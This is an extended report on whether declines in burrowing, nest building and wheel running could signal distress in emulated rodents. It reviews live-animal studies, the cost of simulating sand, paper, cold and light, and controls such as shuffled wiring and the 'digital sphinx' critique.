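Gaskill and colleagues did not test mice in pain, so we can only guess how temperature affects nest building as a sign of pain. Severe cold might hide pain, because a freezing mouse has to build even if it hurts. Moderate cold seems best, since healthy mice then build well but can survive without a nest.

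Nest quality also depends on the nesting material. Gaskill, Pritchett-Corning and colleagues (2013), in *Energy Reallocation to Breeding Performance through Improved Nest Building in Laboratory Mice*, gave 90 breeding pairs either bedding alone, bedding with 8 g of paper strips, or bedding with 8 g of pressed cotton, and scored their nests weekly for six months. Mice built better nests with either material than with bedding alone. With cotton, BALB/c mice built better nests than C57BL/6 mice, but with paper the two strains did equally well, apparently because C57BL/6 mice find compressed material hard to pull apart. CD-1 mice built the worst nests with either material, but this may be partly because they lived in a separate room.

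Pups also affected nest scores, but the direction depended on the nesting material. Parents with paper or cotton built worse nests when they had a litter, whereas parents with only bedding built better ones. The researchers attribute this to nursing mothers overheating and opening up nests that are already warm, and to pups in thin nests needing more shelter. A healthy mother caring for healthy pups can therefore have a lower nest score. Interpreting nest scores as a sign of distress requires knowing how warm both the animal and the room are.

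### Day and night

Rats and mice do most of their running at night. In Makowska and Weary's soil-filled cages, rats also dug, climbed and stood upright far more in the dark, though they did some of each at all hours. The timing of nest building is less clear, because mice often build overnight but can also shred most of a cotton square in half an hour.

A new task can override this rhythm. In the eight-laboratory study, all the burrowing tests took place during the light phase, when rats normally rest, but the rats still moved more than a kilogram of gravel on average. Shepherd and colleagues' mice emptied red tubes just as readily in the morning. The time of day therefore matters less for a short test with a full tube than for digging or running in the home cage.

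Pain also changes the timing of sleep in mice. Burek, Mohamad Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Inflammatory pain in mice induces light cycle-dependent effects on sleep architecture*, put 16 mice in cages with pressure sensors that distinguish the regular breathing of sleep from waking movements. After an injection of CFA in one hind paw, the mice slept more in the dark phase, when they are normally active, and stayed awake for shorter stretches. In the light phase, they slept in shorter bouts. Electrode recordings from other mice showed that both dreaming sleep and deep sleep increased in the dark phase, whether the mice were injected at the start of that phase or 12 hours earlier.

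The effect on sleep was strongest in the first three days. Pitzer and colleagues' mice also ran less for the first three days after CFA, perhaps partly because they were sleeping more. A researcher could check this by dividing the distance run by the time awake. Burek and colleagues made this correction for general movement. After injections at the start of the night, the mice moved about as much per waking hour as before, but after morning injections they moved less per waking hour.

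It is less certain that pain caused the extra sleep. Inflammation releases immune signals that can themselves make an animal sleepy, and the researchers did not test whether a painkiller would restore normal sleep. Every mouse also got a harmless salt-water injection first and CFA a week later, so the order could have affected the results. Salt water alone increased sleep on the first day, although less than CFA did in the dark phase.

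The injection also changed the temperature under the skin, lowering it when CFA was given at the start of the light phase and raising it when CFA was given at the start of the dark phase. If a painful injury can make a mouse colder or warmer, it could change how much nest the mouse needs, as well as making it painful to build one.

For these reasons, night-time recordings are probably better than daytime ones for spotting a decline in home-cage behaviour. Those nights also need to be undisturbed. Burek and colleagues left cage-cleaning days out of their long-term analysis because the cleaning, done at the end of each week, kept the mice awake much longer.

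### Practice and company

Rats usually learn the burrowing test in pairs, because researchers think an animal that sees another one dig is more likely to join in, an effect called social facilitation. The eight laboratories all trained their rats in pairs, so their results can't show how much difference the partner made. Some rats had two training sessions and others had three. Among the uninjected rats, those with three sessions dug less, but there were only four of them, so the difference may well be due to chance.

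Shepherd and colleagues put an empty tube in the home cage of five mice for an hour the day before the test, and every mouse went in within about 15 minutes. The researchers suspect that the mice encouraged each other, but did not compare them with mice that first met the tube alone. The test lasted only 15 minutes, which the researchers prefer partly because longer isolation could stress the mice.

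A companion may also affect how well digging reveals a problem. Digging alongside another rat helped the rats with severe diabetes when pregabalin did not, so a partner could hide a sick animal's decline by getting it to dig.

Living alone seems to matter less for running. Pitzer and colleagues housed some mice in groups of three and others singly for two weeks before giving them CFA. Running fell in much the same way in both, and their paws became equally sensitive. However, singly housed mice with CFA weighed less than singly housed controls after a day and did not gain significant weight during the nine days of testing, whereas group-housed mice with CFA did. All the mice had to run alone, because the counter records turns of the wheel but not which animal made them. The experiment therefore compares mice that differed in their earlier housing, and with six animals per group it could have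 missed a moderate difference.

Cage-mates affect nest building because they are a source of warmth. Gaskill and colleagues' mice huddled together in the cooler cages, so the 6 g of nesting material that was enough for three mice might not be enough for one. A lone emulated mouse would presumably need more material or a slightly warmer habitat to behave like the mice in that experiment.

### The digging or the burrow?

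If an emulated rodent digs because it needs a burrow, it may have no reason to dig when it starts with a finished one, and a low burrowing score would be a sign that its needs are met. If it needs the digging itself, it should keep digging anyway, and a decline would be more worrying.

What digging depends on seems to differ between species. The experiments that Makowska and Weary cite suggest that gerbils dig mainly to get a burrow, since a good artificial one largely satisfies them, while mice dig at least partly for the sake of digging. Makowska and Weary's own rats often stopped what they were doing on an upper level of the cage and ran down to dig, which looks more like an urge to dig than a need for shelter. But some of that digging may have been to repair the tunnels, which kept changing shape.

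Amari, Mary and colleagues (2024), in *Positive effect of a diggable substrate*, studied a colony of naked mole-rats, which are burrowing rodents, at a Paris zoo. The colony had always lived in plastic tunnels and boxes with nothing to dig. When the researchers put diggable reptile bedding in some extra tunnels, the animals quickly began to gnaw through it and did not stop until they had emptied the tube or the session ended. They entered an upward-sloping tunnel half full of bedding about seven times a minute, compared with 0.8 times for an empty one. After several days with the bedding, they still entered an empty tunnel only 0.8 times a minute, so the bedding itself attracted them.

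The mole-rats had often gnawed the walls of their tunnels, and the researchers wondered whether this was frustrated digging. The average number of animals gnawing the walls of the narrow main tunnel fell from 2.6 to 1.0 with one digging material and to 0.8 with a mixture of two. However, the material came with a new tunnel, so the number may have fallen because many animals went there. The share of animals in the narrow tunnel that gnawed its walls fell much less, from 44% to 36% and 33%. Across both main tunnels, only the mixture reduced gnawing significantly. The study also had only one colony and no comparison group.

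Amari and colleagues argue that the result of a behaviour can matter more to an animal than the behaviour itself. Their example is cows, which prefer an automatic brush to a tree for scratching and will push open much heavier doors to reach it. Their own mole-rats don't fit this well, because the colony already had working tunnels for shelter, yet the animals dug until none of the material was left. The novelty of the material may explain some of this digging, and it would be useful to know whether they still dug as eagerly after several months.

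Mice build less when they are warm, so warmth is clearly a large part of why they build nests. But some mice carried paper even into cages that were already warm enough, and Gaskill and colleagues think nests may also offer shelter. Running on a wheel produces nothing and leaves the mouse where it started, so the running itself must be what attracts it.

To investigate why a particular gerbil is digging less, a researcher could fill in its burrow. If it had stopped because the burrow was finished, it should start digging again. If it didn't, the researcher would have more reason to suspect pain or illness, although a tired or frightened gerbil might not dig either.

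### What each behaviour needs

The table lists what a real or virtual habitat must provide. "Shown" means that researchers compared live animals with and without the feature, or with different amounts of it. "Inferred" means that the requirement follows from common practice or from how the behaviour works. The last column covers sensitivity to pain, for which there is much less evidence.

| Behaviour | Required feature | Effect on healthy animals | Effect on sensitivity to pain |
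|---|---|---|---|
| Burrowing, rats | Sand, gravel or soil in place of food pellets | Shown | No difference found between materials; results with painkillers conflict |
| Burrowing, rats | Soil damp enough to hold a tunnel (not needed for the tube test) | Inferred | Untested |
| Burrowing, mice | A tube or burrow that is not brightly lit | Shown | Tested only for migraine-like pain, with no drop in either tube |
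| Burrowing, mice | Enough work that healthy animals don't finish early | Shown: they empty a small tube in 15 minutes | Inferred |
| Burrowing, rats | Practice, usually with a partner | Inferred | Untested |
| Burrowing, gerbils | No finished burrow | Shown; mice dig even with an intact burrow | Untested |
| Nest building, mice | Loose material, about 6 g or more for three mice | Shown | Untested |
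| Nest building, mice | Air well below 30°C, with no warmer place nearby | Shown | Inferred |
| Nest building, mice | A body that produces and loses heat | Inferred | Inferred |
| Wheel running | A wheel that is available at night | Shown | Inferred from sleep and running after CFA |
| Grooming | Fur that gets dirty or wet | Inferred | Untested |

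## Can present simulators supply soil, nest material, cold and night?

Existing simulators can easily supply a running wheel and could probably give a virtual rat a tube of gravel to empty, but nest material is much harder. Cold and darkness take almost no computing to simulate, but they would have little effect on an emulated mouse unless it had a body temperature, working eyes and a body clock. Simulated rodents have so far mostly walked and run on hard ground, and none of those described below has dug a hole or built a nest.

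### Where simulated rodents have lived

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, measured laboratory rats and built a matching body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained an artificial neural network to make the body run along a corridor with gaps in the floor, collect orbs in a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl, and tap a ball twice with a forepaw, 0.8 seconds apart. The virtual rat reared, jumped and climbed, but its environments contained nothing it could dig or tear.

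The network learned these tasks because the program rewarded it for progress. A reward for moving gravel might well get it to dig, but we would learn little about welfare from the result, because real rats dig without being rewarded.

Later groups trained networks to copy recorded rats, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-MJX*, turned the technique into open-source software for several species. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) describes a virtual rat that can also produce varied, rat-like movement at random, without a task. This sounds closer to how an undisturbed rat behaves in its cage, but the virtual rat was trained on one hour of a rat walking, rearing, sitting and grooming in an open arena, so it did not learn to dig. Each random run also lasted only five seconds, while a burrowing test usually lasts an hour.

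Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, improved the 2019 body and called the result Rat v2. Its controller copies known cell types and connections from the mammalian spinal cord, but training determined most of the connection strengths. The controller learned to make the body stand, walk, trot and bound on flat ground, and it coped with bumps it had not met in training. The team left rearing and grooming for future work.

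In this body, all the fingers of a forepaw move together, so the rat could scoop gravel but would struggle to handle a strip of paper. It can open its jaw but would feel nothing in its mouth, because it has touch sensors only on its paws. Its fur is cosmetic, so it can't get dirty and gives the rat no reason to groom.

Oota, Yokota and Mori (2026), in *Mus siliconus*, propose a virtual mouse with touch sensors on its paws, skin and whiskers. In their simplest version, the signal from a sensor is

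$$I = k \max(0,\; F - F_{\text{th}})$$

where $F$ is the force on the skin, $F_{\text{th}}$ the threshold below which the sensor stays silent, and $k$ its sensitivity. Inflammation makes real paws over-sensitive, which would mean a lower threshold or a higher $k$. The paper sets out a plan and reports no simulation of a behaving mouse.

| Model | Ground and objects | Senses |
|---|---|---|
| Merel and colleagues | Corridor with gaps, maze with orbs, hilly bowl, field with balls to tap | Joints, balance, paw touch, head camera |
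| *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* | Open arena with scented treats | Joints, balance, paw touch, a simple sense of smell |
| Oota and colleagues (proposal) | No particular habitat | Joints and muscles, touch on paws, skin and whiskers |
| Bhattasali and colleagues | Flat ground, bumps in one test | Joints, balance, paw force, head camera (the walking controller uses only joints and paws) |

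Simulations of other species have much the same limits. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) reviews simulated animals from worms to humans and finds that their bodies often consist of rigid parts without detailed sense organs, and that complex environments are still difficult to model.

### Simulating every grain

MuJoCo's ordinary ground pushes back against a paw until the paw stops, so an emulated rodent can't dig into it. Loose ground needs a different method, and the most direct is to simulate every grain.

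In each time step of the discrete element method, the program finds the grains that touch, calculates how hard they push and rub against each other, and uses those forces to move them. *Contact-Implicit Modeling and Simulation of a Snake Robot* (2025) explains how to prepare the ground. The programmer sets the density, stiffness and friction of the grains, joins spheres into irregular clumps that resemble real sand, and drops the clumps into a container to settle. Friction controls how steep a heap can get before it slides.

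The method provides almost everything needed to simulate a paw digging. Holes, heaps and small avalanches all result from the contacts between grains, and a single stone can press on a single toe. This pressure matters because pain from digging is probably the main reason rats with inflamed paws dig less.

The drawback is the cost, which depends heavily on grain size. The standard burrowing test for rats uses 2,500 g of gravel or sand. If the gravel consists of stone spheres 5 mm across, with a density of 2.65 g/cm³, the number of grains is

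$$N = \frac{2500}{2.65 \times \frac{\pi}{6} \times 0.5^3} \approx 14{,}000$$

Sand grains 0.5 mm across are a tenth as wide as 5 mm particles, so each weighs a thousandth as much and the tube holds about 14 million of them.

Finer grains also need shorter time steps, because the simulation becomes unstable if a pressure wave can cross a grain in less than one step. The manual of the grain simulator Yade (2023) estimates the longest safe step as

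$$\Delta t = r\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{E}}$$

where $r$ is the radius of a grain, $\rho$ its density and $E$ its stiffness. Grains ten times smaller need steps ten times shorter. With a thousand times as many grains and ten times as many steps, the sand costs about ten thousand times as much to simulate as the gravel.

Yade takes roughly a microsecond to compute each grain at each step. For stone with a stiffness of 50 gigapascals, one processor core would take nearly three years to simulate an hour-long burrowing test in gravel, and almost 30,000 years for the same test in sand. Programmers can make the grains artificially soft to allow longer steps, but grains that are too soft flatten under load. Grains a thousand times softer would cut the gravel test to about a month and the sand test to about 900 years.

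Simulations can also save time by using graphics processors, which handle many grains at once, or by using larger grains. In *Adaptive coarse-graining for large-scale DEM simulations* (2017), a simulation with larger grains throughout ran about ten times faster than the original. A version that kept fine grains where detail mattered had a little over a third as many grains as the original and saved less time. In a burrowing tube, the grains could be fine around the rat's paws and coarse at the far end, but the fine region would have to move with the rat.

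The simplest way to simulate fewer objects is to replace sand with gravel, which seems to reveal pain in live rats about as well. Mice will clear food pellets, which are larger than gravel, so a tube for an emulated mouse might need even fewer objects.

### Simulating sand as a continuous material

The material point method treats sand as one continuous material, represented by a set of points. Each point carries the mass, velocity and deformation of a small lump of sand. In each step, the program transfers these values to a grid, calculates the forces there, and uses the result to move the points. Because each point represents a lump rather than a single grain, finer sand doesn't require more points. According to *SandSim* (2026), this has become the standard method for simulating many complex materials, including sand.

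The program also needs a rule for when the sand gives way. In simplified form, the largest sideways stress the material can bear is

$$\tau_{\max} = c + \mu p$$

where $p$ is the pressure on it, $\mu$ its internal friction and $c$ its cohesion, or stickiness. Dry sand has no cohesion, so the roof of a tunnel, which has little pressure holding it together, falls in. Damp soil has some, which is why Makowska and Weary had to keep watering their rats' soil. A programmer could set $c$ once and never water anything.

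*RoboField* (2026) shows that it is now practical to simulate a robot standing on a patch of desert sand made of about 2.6 million points, 4 mm apart. MuJoCo moves the robot, a second program moves the sand, and the two programs exchange velocities and forces. At the same spacing, a bed of soil 50 cm square and 30 cm deep, as deep as Makowska and Weary's, would need only about 1.2 million points.

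That spacing is too coarse for a rat. The grid cells in that simulation are 8 mm wide and a rat's forepaw is only about a centimetre across, so the paw would move the soil in coarse lumps. With points 1 mm apart, the soil bed would need 75 million points. A burrowing tube holds only about 1.6 litres, which would need 1.6 million points at the same spacing. Simulating a tube of sand therefore looks feasible with this method, although simulating every grain would take far too much computation.

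The method spreads the load smoothly over the skin of the paw, so it does not represent the pressure of individual stones. That is reasonable for fine sand but not for gravel, where much of the discomfort may come from a few hard edges.

### Using a formula for the force

Resistive force theory leaves out the sand altogether and calculates only how hard it would push back. The program divides the surface of a foot into small plates. In simplified form, the force on each plate is

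$$F = \zeta\, \alpha\, z A$$

where $z$ is its depth, $A$ its area, $\alpha$ a factor that depends on the plate's angle and direction of movement, and $\zeta$ a measure of how firm the sand is. Adding up the plates gives the force on the foot.

Brown, Treers and Daltorio (2026), in *Simulating Robotic Locomotion in Sand*, added this to MuJoCo and compared it with a real six-legged robot in a sandbox. The simulated robot's walking distance and the depth its feet sank were within 7% of the real robot's. Five seconds of walking took about two minutes to compute on a desktop computer. They cite run times of one to two hours for three seconds of a continuum simulation, and up to 19 days for some grain-by-grain simulations.

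The method can't measure burrowing, though, because the simulated sand always stays flat. A virtual rat that dug would feel realistic resistance but move no sand, so its burrowing score would be zero whether it was healthy or in pain. The formula also assumes speeds below about 20 cm per second, and a digging rat's paws probably move faster than that.

Engineers have developed ways to simulate soil with less computation. *Interactive Shaping of Granular Media Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a model that tracks only how the surface deforms. This works for heaps and pits, but a surface with one height at each spot can't represent a tunnel, which has both a floor and a roof. The simulator in *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (2025) stores soil in a three-dimensional grid and turns it into moving lumps only where a shovel cuts into it. Something similar might suit a burrow,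 since most of the soil around a rat isn't moving at any given moment. But programmers would have to adapt a model designed for a 66-tonne excavator to paws that weigh a few grams.

### Could a virtual rat dig today?

Simulated digging can match real digging fairly well, at least for robots. In *DDBot* (2025), researchers worked out digging movements in simulation for six tasks in soil and sand, then had a real robot perform the best ones, with very similar results. This is encouraging for simulating the physics of digging, but the robot followed planned movements, whereas a rat has to adjust each stroke to what it feels.

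The most convenient tool may be *Alloy* (Gupta and Rohilla, November 2026), an engine that combines robots, sand, liquids, cloth, paper and cables in a single scene. The programmer describes each object, and the software chooses a method for simulating it, which for sand is the material point method. When a gripper pushes on a soft object, the object pushes back, and a paw in sand would need the same kind of feedback. The engine also accepts bodies written for MuJoCo, such as Rat v2.

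Someone could probably put Rat v2 in a box of virtual sand now, but it is less certain that the sand would behave properly. Gupta and Rohilla list ten checks against textbook formulas, covering friction, rods, liquids and soft solids, but none involves sand. The rat also has no circuits for digging, so it would walk across the sand without burrowing.

### Nest material

A pad of pressed cotton is a bad choice for a simulation because it contains so many fibres, which all bend and rub against their neighbours. Cotton fibre weighs about 0.17 mg per metre, so a 2.5 g pad contains roughly 15 km of it, or nearly 600,000 fibres if each is 2.5 cm long. Paper strips are much easier to simulate. Six grams of office paper, about the minimum that Gaskill and colleagues recommend for mice, makes 250 strips 3 mm wide and 10 cm long.

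The strips would still have to tangle and hold their shape. Tangling requires friction wherever two strips touch, and a nest has thousands of such contacts. Gupta and Rohilla tested some of the physics involved, including how rods bend and twist and how a rope grips a post. *Robot Excavation and Manipulation of Geometrically Cohesive Granular Media* (2025) studies particles that catch on each other. To hold a shape, the strips need to keep their creases. A perfectly springy strip straightens as soon as the mouse lets go, and a dome of such strips would slowly push itself apart.

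Tearing is a separate problem, because the program has to split one object into two mid-run. A common shortcut is to build the material from small pieces joined by bonds that break above a certain force. This could imitate the shredding test of Garner and colleagues, in which mice pull cotton off the cage lid. A pad made of a few hundred tufts would be enough, since the result depends only on the weight left hanging. The breaking force would matter, because even a healthy mouse would fail if it were too high, and a mouse in pain would succeed if it were too low.

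Ready-cut strips avoid the tearing problem, and live mice build good nests with them. A simulated mouse would still have to pick up the strips, carry them and tuck them in, which would be difficult with joined fingers and no sense of touch in its mouth.

### Cold

The air temperature in a virtual habitat can be a single number. To make it matter, the program needs an equation for the mouse's body temperature $T_b$:

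$$C\frac{dT_b}{dt} = M - \frac{T_b - T_a}{R_{\text{body}} + R_{\text{nest}}}$$

$C$ is the heat needed to warm the body by one degree, $M$ is the heat the mouse produces, $T_a$ is the air temperature, and the two $R$ values are the insulation from its body and its nest. The last term is the heat the mouse loses. A better nest raises $R_{\text{nest}}$, so the mouse loses less heat and can produce less of it.

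Suppose a mouse has a body temperature of 37°C and no nest. It is 7 degrees warmer than the air at 30°C and 15 degrees warmer at 22°C, so it loses about 2.1 times as much heat (15/7) at the lower temperature. To produce no more heat at 22°C than at 30°C, it needs a nest that adds slightly more insulation than its body provides. This model is crude, since real mice eat only about 60% more at room temperature than at 30°C, probably partly because they curl up and huddle.

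The program also has to estimate $R_{\text{nest}}$ from the shape of the nest. It could simulate the air between the strips, but a rough rule based on how much of the mouse the strips cover would probably be accurate enough. Solving the equation then takes almost no computation.

None of this gives an emulated mouse a reason to build a nest. If its brain received no temperature signals, the program could lower $T_a$ to freezing and the mouse would behave as before. The emulation needs virtual nerve endings that respond to cold skin and brain circuits that respond to a falling body temperature. None of the virtual rodents above can sense temperature.

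It also needs an energy budget, with a store of energy that heat production uses up and food replaces, and hunger when the store runs low. Otherwise the mouse could shiver indefinitely without needing more food, and a nest would save it no energy. Cold skin alone might still make it build, since real mice start building long before they run out of energy. But it would not have to weigh the effort of building against the food a nest saves, and this trade-off may affect how much a mouse in pain still builds.

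### Light and dark

Any simulator that can render images can dim the lights, but an emulated mouse must also see and respond to light as a real one does. Rat v2's camera has 64 by 64 pixels and records red, green and blue, like a camera made for people. A real mouse sees a red tube as dark, but an emulated mouse using such a camera would see it as bright and might not go in.

Light also sets the body clock, through signals from the eyes. In real rodents, a small group of brain cells keeps time using genes that switch on and off over about 24 hours. This cycle happens inside the cells, so a map of the brain's wiring doesn't include it. An emulation built from the wiring alone might detect darkness without becoming more inclined to run.

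The virtual day also has to match the emulation's speed, so the virtual lamp should count simulated hours, which is easy to arrange. Brown and colleagues' walking robot ran about 25 times slower than real time. At that speed, a simulated day lasts 25 real days, and ten days of observation after an injury would take more than eight months. If the lamp followed the laboratory's clock by mistake, the lights would go on or off every 29 minutes as the mouse experienced it. With the same mistake, an emulation running ten times faster than real time would get five days of light followed by five days of darkness.

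### The wheel

A running wheel is a rigid object that turns on one hinge, which simulators like MuJoCo handle well. If $\theta$ is the angle it has turned and $r$ its radius, its motion follows

$$J\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = rF - b\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

where $J$ is the wheel's resistance to being sped up, $F$ the push from the mouse's feet along the rim, and $b$ the friction in the axle. The distance run is $r\theta$, so the wheel needs no separate counter.

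Rat v2 might be able to run on a wheel with little extra training, since it can already run at up to a metre per second and wouldn't need to turn. But it runs at whatever speed the experimenter sets, so the distance it covered would reflect that setting and its coordination, not how much it wanted to run.

### Which features are hardest?

The table lists features from easiest to hardest to simulate. This order is a judgement based on the requirements described above, and it would differ if the table ranked demands on the emulated brain. Cold air, for example, is easy to simulate, but the emulated brain needs temperature senses, hunger and the circuits that connect them.

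| Feature | What the simulator must do | What the emulated animal needs |
|---|---|---|
| Running wheel | Turn one hinge | An urge to run |
| Light and dark | Change a lamp on simulated time | Rodent-like eyes and a body clock |
| Cold air | Solve one heat equation | Temperature senses, control of body heat, an energy budget |
| Tube of gravel | Move about 14,000 grains and return their forces to the paws | Paw touch, control of digging strokes, an urge to dig |
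| Soil that holds tunnels | Move millions of points with the right cohesion | The same, plus a way to find its way in the dark |
| Paper strips | Bend, crease and tangle hundreds of strips | A mouth and paws that can grip and feel |
| Pressed cotton | Tear and tangle hundreds of thousands of fibres | The same |

The gravel tube looks like the most worthwhile addition to an emulated rat's habitat. It is harder to simulate than a wheel, but burrowing is a better-supported sign of pain than wheel running. Nest material would be harder to simulate than the gravel tube and less informative.

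## When could a decline in a virtual habitat be read as distress?

A drop in digging, nest building or running would be reasonable evidence of distress in an emulated rodent if five conditions held:

1. When healthy, the emulation shows the behaviour at a steady rate.
2. The behaviour changes with cold, light and digging material as it does in live animals.
3. The behaviour falls when harmful input starts and recovers when that input stops.
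4. Nothing is wrong with the body's movement, its senses or the physics of the habitat.
5. Nobody has trained the decline into it.

The simulated rodents described so far do not meet the first condition for digging or nesting, because they do neither. An emulation that met all five conditions would be in a state that functions as distress does in a live rodent. In his simulated tail example, Sandberg left open whether software can feel such a state, and tests in a virtual habitat cannot answer that question.

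### Baseline, surroundings and harm

The baseline should match the animal that researchers copied. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that tests of an emulation should measure how closely it corresponds to the original, not how well it performs. The emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too. Many healthy rats hardly dig, and an emulation of one of them should hardly dig either, which would make it a poor choice for detecting distress from a decline in digging. Researchers would have to measure the rat's digging before they scanned its brain, since current scanning methods cut the brain into thin slices.

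One emulation is only one animal, but its operators can save its state and restart it many times with different random noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

runs in each condition. The drop in the eight-laboratory study was about 0.7 standard deviations, which gives 32 runs with the suspected problem and 32 without it. That assumes the runs vary as much as live rats do. They would probably vary less, so fewer might be enough. However many runs there are, they only tell us about this one emulation, and another rat's might react differently.

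To check whether an emulated animal responds to its surroundings as a live one does, researchers could put both in matching habitats. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes this approach for vision, with newborn chicks in controlled chambers and learning machines in video-game versions of the same settings. Going by experiments on live mice, an emulated mouse should build worse nests as the air approaches 30°C and clear more bedding from a dark tube than from a brightly lit one. If it built the same nest at 20°C and 32°C, cold would not be what makes it build, and a poor nest would be hard to interpret.

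The harmful input could imitate an inflamed paw by making the virtual pain-sensing neurons fire at a lighter touch than usual. If the emulation resembles the average rat given CFA, digging should fall by very roughly a third within a day. Researchers could then return the neurons to normal or silence them. The result would be easier to interpret than the effect of a painkiller, because neither change would sedate the animal. They would still have to silence the same neurons in a healthy copy to check whether doing so makes any rat dig more.

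This test can miss pain that starts in the brain. If wrong synapse strengths kept an emulated rat in constant pain, silencing the neurons in its paws would change nothing. The emulation might also lack the chemistry that turns an injury into a lasting change of behaviour. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a forum post about Eon's fly, argues that a model with a missing signalling pathway can work well until something activates that pathway in the real animal. This may well be true of pain, so an emulation that digs normally when healthy could still respond wrongly to an injury.

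### Ruling out faults

An emulated rat might dig less only because its virtual leg is badly tuned. Wang-Chen and Ramdya note that modellers often have to guess how strongly a virtual muscle or motor responds to a command, because the real values are hard to measure. They also describe replaying recorded movements in a simulation to calculate forces that nobody could measure in the animal, which could help to find such faults.

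For digging, researchers could save a complete record of one healthy hour and replay different parts of it later:

- **The movements.** The program forces the paws along their recorded paths. If much less gravel leaves the tube than before, the physics of the gravel has changed.
- **The commands to the muscles.** If the paws no longer follow roughly the same paths, the fault is in the body. Only the first second or so is informative, because tiny differences in how the stones fall soon add up.
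- **The sensory signals.** The program feeds the recorded signals to the brain model. If the brain now responds differently, something inside it has changed.

A change inside the brain could be distress or a numerical error. Linssen and Koene warn that time steps that are too long can make neurons fire in unison when they otherwise wouldn't. The effect gradually disappears as the steps get shorter, so halving the step and running the same hour again can test for it. Eon Systems concedes that exchanging information between its fly's brain and body every 15 milliseconds may be too infrequent for some behaviours.

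### The digital sphinx

Even a virtual animal that moves perfectly may owe its behaviour to training. Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington demonstrated this with a deliberately absurd model, which they describe in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the wiring of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to the virtual body of a fruit fly. In simplified form, the model is

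$$h_{t+1} = f(W h_t + s_t), \qquad a_t = D_\theta(h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the activity of the worm's neurons at time $t$, $W$ is their wiring, $s_t$ is what the fly's body senses, and $a_t$ is the set of commands to its legs. $D_\theta$ is an ordinary artificial network between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs. The researchers left $W$ alone and trained $D_\theta$ by reinforcement learning to reproduce the walk of a real fly. They used the same software with which other groups make virtual rats imitate live ones.

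The fly walked realistically. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come largely from the trained network. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's wiring.

The three reviewers for eLife welcomed the warning, but one said the team should have tested this last claim, for example by replacing the worm's wiring with a random network, a shuffled version of the same wiring or some other simple system. The other two pointed out that wriggling and walking are both rhythmic, so the trained network may have used a real rhythm from the worm's wiring. One of them suspected that behaviours without a rhythm would be harder to produce this way. The same reviewer asked how the team could have recognised a useless model from its results if they hadn't already known it was absurd. eLife published the paper unrevised, without a reply to the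 reviews.

The sphinx was partly a response to Eon's fly. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agrees that the company's fly is not a full copy and says he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. In the same article, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says he thinks any random network connected to that body in this way might produce a walking fly.

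Even when a model's wiring comes from the right species, its behaviour may come partly from training. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) turns the fly's own connectome into a controller and trains it to walk, turn and fly. To find out how much of such a skill comes from the wiring, researchers have to give the same training to a network with shuffled wiring and compare the two.

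The sphinx reproduced the form of a movement, whereas a burrowing test measures how much an animal chooses to dig in an hour, so the sphinx is only limited evidence against home-cage measures. The amount of digging depends on practice, light and the state of the animal, and a network trained only to move its legs like a digging rat wouldn't necessarily reproduce it. But engineers can train a network to reproduce amounts as well.

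### A controller trained on rats in pain

Suppose that engineers film rats with inflamed paws and train a controller to imitate them. Training adjusts the controller's settings $\theta$ to make this error as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \left\lVert x_t^{\text{virtual}}(\theta) - x_t^{\text{recorded}} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the posture of the virtual or the recorded rat at time $t$. If the recorded rats spent less time digging, the error is smallest when the virtual rat digs less too. The formula has no term for what either rat feels, so the decline would appear whether or not the controller felt pain.

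Such a controller could pass the test of harm and recovery. If the engineers also gave it a signal that was on for inflamed rats and off for healthy ones, it would learn to dig less whenever the signal was on. If they added recordings of inflamed rats on ibuprofen and a second signal for the drug, it would also learn to reverse the decline when the drug signal was on. A researcher who didn't know about the training might find the result very convincing.

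The simplest way to rule out imitation is to train the controller only on recordings of healthy animals and to publish those recordings. If the emulated rat then digs less when its pain-sensing neurons fire, it can't be copying a decline from its training data. It might still dig less because the unfamiliar signals confuse the controller, so researchers should also test equally strong signals that are unfamiliar but harmless, such as constant light touch on the back. Confusion would probably reduce digging in both cases, but pain should reduce it only when the pain-sensing neurons fire.

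Researchers should also repeat the experiment on an emulated rat with shuffled wiring and the same training. If this rat digs as much as the original when healthy and cuts back as much after the imitation injury, the decline is no evidence that the copied brain circuits are in a state like pain.

### Published proposals for testing emulations

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a living animal's. Each species would have its own test, so an artificial beaver would have to build a dam. Researchers would work up to the full test through easier tasks, comparing the artificial animal's behaviour with existing recordings of real animals. Zador and colleagues named nest building as something no machine could then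 do, and it would be a natural part of the test for mice. But the sphinx's realistic walk suggests that training alone could be enough to pass at least some of these tests.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, therefore want the activity inside the model to match as well. They don't demand a perfect match, since no two brains are identical. For a chosen measure of distance $M$, they compare two sets of distances:

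$$\Delta_{\text{animals}} = \{M(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{M(X_m, X_i)\}$$

$X_i$ is the set of measurements from animal $i$, and $X_m$ is the set from the model. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the model is not systematically further from the animals than the animals are from each other.

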